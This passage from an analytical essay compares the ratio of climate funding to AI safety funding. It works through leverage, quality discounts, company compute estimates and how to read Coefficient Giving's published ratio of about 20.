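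The forecast for AI safety could also be too high. If Coefficient Giving gives its planned $1 billion but everyone else gives only half of what Manifund expects, the total is about $1.4 billion and the ratio is 8–13. But growth could soon push the ratio down again, and Coefficient is planning for a possible wave of new donors.

Figures for past years change too, but not by enough to matter here. The sum of one of the two Coefficient grant lists used in Manifund's 2025 total fell from $97 million to $85 million in two weeks, apparently because Coefficient re-dated or reclassified some grants. That $12 million drop changes the 2025 ratio by less than one.

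Leaving individual donors out of the climate total has a much larger effect. The $6 billion that foundations gave in 2024 is only about 3 times the AI safety giving expected in 2026.

### All spending

Dividing $2 trillion of climate finance by the low and high totals for AI safety gives ratios of about 910 and 360. Using $3 billion for AI safety gives about 670. If every leading company gave safety 20% of its computing power, the share OpenAI once promised, AI safety spending would be about $10 billion and the ratio would be about 200.

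The definition of climate finance makes little difference to the ratio. ClimateWorks' giving total covers only mitigation, so the closest match is the $1.9 trillion of mitigation finance that the Climate Policy Initiative (2026) counted for 2024. Using that figure lowers the ratio from 670 to about 630. Removing household spending from the full climate finance total instead, on the grounds that many people buy electric cars for reasons other than climate, lowers the ratio to about 560.

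A climate finance figure that is a year or two old is also good enough for this comparison, because growth has slowed. According to the Climate Policy Initiative, climate finance grew by 30% in 2021, but by only 6% in 2024 and an estimated 2–3% in 2025.

A quality discount matters much more. If nine-tenths of climate finance achieves nothing, the useful part is $200 billion and the ratio falls to 36–91. The ratio is 67 with AI safety at $3 billion and 20 with it at $10 billion.

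That calculation assumes that every dollar of AI safety spending is useful. If the same tenfold discount applies to company safety spending, the AI safety total falls to $1.8–2.4 billion and the ratio rises to about 80–110. The range is also much narrower, because after the discount the guess about company spending has little effect on the total.

### What the next gift changes

The earlier model compares a climate gift that influences other people's spending with S/k, where S is all the money already spent on influence. It compares an AI safety gift that directly funds the work with all AI safety spending. Setting S at $15 billion, the middle of ClimateWorks' range, counts every climate gift as influence funding, which certainly overstates S.

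With k at 0.05, doubling climate gifts would make all climate spending about 3.5% more useful:

- S/k for climate: $15 billion ÷ 0.05 = $300 billion
- ratio to AI safety work: $300 billion ÷ $3 billion = 100

The next climate gift then does as much good as a dollar of direct work in a field where everyone together spends $300 billion.

When k is 0.0075, S/k is $2 trillion and the result matches the all-spending comparison. If k were lower, a climate donor would do better to pay for a solar farm, so the all-spending ratio is the highest a sensible climate donor should face.

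With k at 1, S/k is only $15 billion, which is 5 times the $3 billion of AI safety work. But doubling climate gifts would then double the usefulness of all climate spending. An extra $15 billion from donors would do as much good as an extra $2 trillion from everyone else, and no climate campaign has produced evidence of an effect close to that size.

Dividing the all-spending ratio by the leverage of the climate gift gives the same results more quickly. This works because leverage in the model is kF/S, where F is ordinary spending, so S/k equals F divided by leverage. With k at 0.05, leverage is about 6.7, and the ratio is 670 ÷ 6.7 = 100.

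The generous value of S, $15 billion, also has to be paired with a larger k. The evidence on climate campaigns supported average leverage between zero and about 15, which gives a k of at most 0.03 when S includes only the $1.9–3.9 billion that foundations spend on influence. If S is $15 billion, leverage of 15 gives a k of about 0.11. S/k is about $130 billion in both cases. Combining the larger S with the smaller k would give $500 billion, nearly four times too much.

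If the climate gift has leverage of 15, the AI safety gift does 24–61 times as much good. The climate gift would need leverage of 360–910 to match it. Even if the carbon-removal group Carbon180 really had leverage of 136, the AI safety gift would do about 3–7 times as much good.

The climate gift can be the better one if the quality discount also applies. Suppose only a tenth of climate finance is useful, and a campaign moves money into that tenth. The climate gift then needs leverage of only 36–91 to match the AI safety gift, so a group that really had leverage of 136 would be the better choice. If the leverage were 17, the top of the range for the Beyond Coal campaign, the AI safety gift would be 2–5 times as good. A donor who has found an unusually effective climate group could therefore reasonably choose it over AI safety, even though the typical climate gift does far less good than the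 AI safety gift.

If gifts in both fields influence others equally well, k cancels out and the ratio is $15 billion ÷ $1.85 billion, or about 8, however much governments, banks and companies spend. Comparing gifts with gifts gives exactly the right answer only in this case.

This case makes the strong assumption that all AI safety gifts are influence funding, while the grants with a clear purpose suggest that only a quarter to two-fifths are. If a third to two-thirds of climate gifts are influence funding, as the foundation data suggest, the comparison becomes $5–10 billion for climate against about $0.5–0.7 billion for AI safety, a ratio of about 7–22.

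The value of k may also differ between climate and AI safety. If a 1% increase in influence funding achieves half as much in AI safety as in climate, the ratio of 8 falls to 4. If it achieves twice as much, counting changes in companies' conduct as well as in spending, the ratio rises to 16.

### Which input matters most

Here is how much each input can change a ratio that uses it, over the range the evidence allows:

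- leverage of a climate gift, from 1 to 15: 15 times
- quality discount on climate finance, from none to tenfold: 10 times
- year of AI safety giving, from the 2024 records to the 2026 forecast: 7.5 times
- total AI safety spending, from $2.2 billion to $10 billion: 4.5 times
- climate giving, from the bottom to the top of ClimateWorks' range: 1.6 times
- definition of climate finance, from mitigation only to a count that includes power grids: 1.2 times

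Leverage matters most, but it has the weakest evidence of any input. Climate finance is the best-measured number in the comparison, but a more precise figure would hardly change anyone's decision. A donor would get a better answer by finding out what a particular campaign is likely to change.

Nearly all the uncertainty about AI safety spending comes from the companies. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) gives Anthropic's expense for the first half of the year. If 0.5% of that went to safety, it would be about $45 million, and at 5% it would be about $450 million. The difference, about $400 million for one company over six months, is more than all the governments' AI safety budgets for the year.

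Some evidence supports the low end of the range. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, roughly estimated company staffing and suggested that the people focused on safety might fit on a single transatlantic flight. That would be a few hundred people, close to the 300 in the low estimate. But a few hundred researchers can use a great deal of computing power, so a headcount cannot settle whether the low end is right.

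Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that the public should be able to see how AI companies allocate their computing power, and Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators monitor its own figures. If every leading developer reported safety separately, analysts could replace the largest guess in the AI safety total with a measurement.

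### How to read a published ratio

To interpret a ratio between two fields' funding, readers need to know what the gifts do, which years and definitions the ratio uses, and what other money it leaves out.

What the gifts do determines which other spending matters. If gifts in both fields influence others equally well, a reader can ignore other spending. If gifts in either field pay for the work itself, the comparison has to include everyone else's spending on that work.

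Coefficient Giving claims a ratio of about 20. Many AI safety gifts pay for the work itself, so the AI safety figure should include government and company spending on that work, while the right climate figure depends on leverage.

Replacing Coefficient's 2023 and 2024 figures with the newest ones lowers the ratio to 6–10, or about 3 if the climate total includes only foundations. The claim also excludes $2 trillion of climate finance and roughly $0.6–3.7 billion of government and company spending on AI safety. Including both raises the ratio to 360–910.

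The corrections change the ratio in opposite directions, and the one for missing money is much larger. Dividing by leverage of 15 brings the ratio back down to 24–61, not far above the original 20. The figures are close by coincidence, since Coefficient's calculation included neither climate finance nor leverage.
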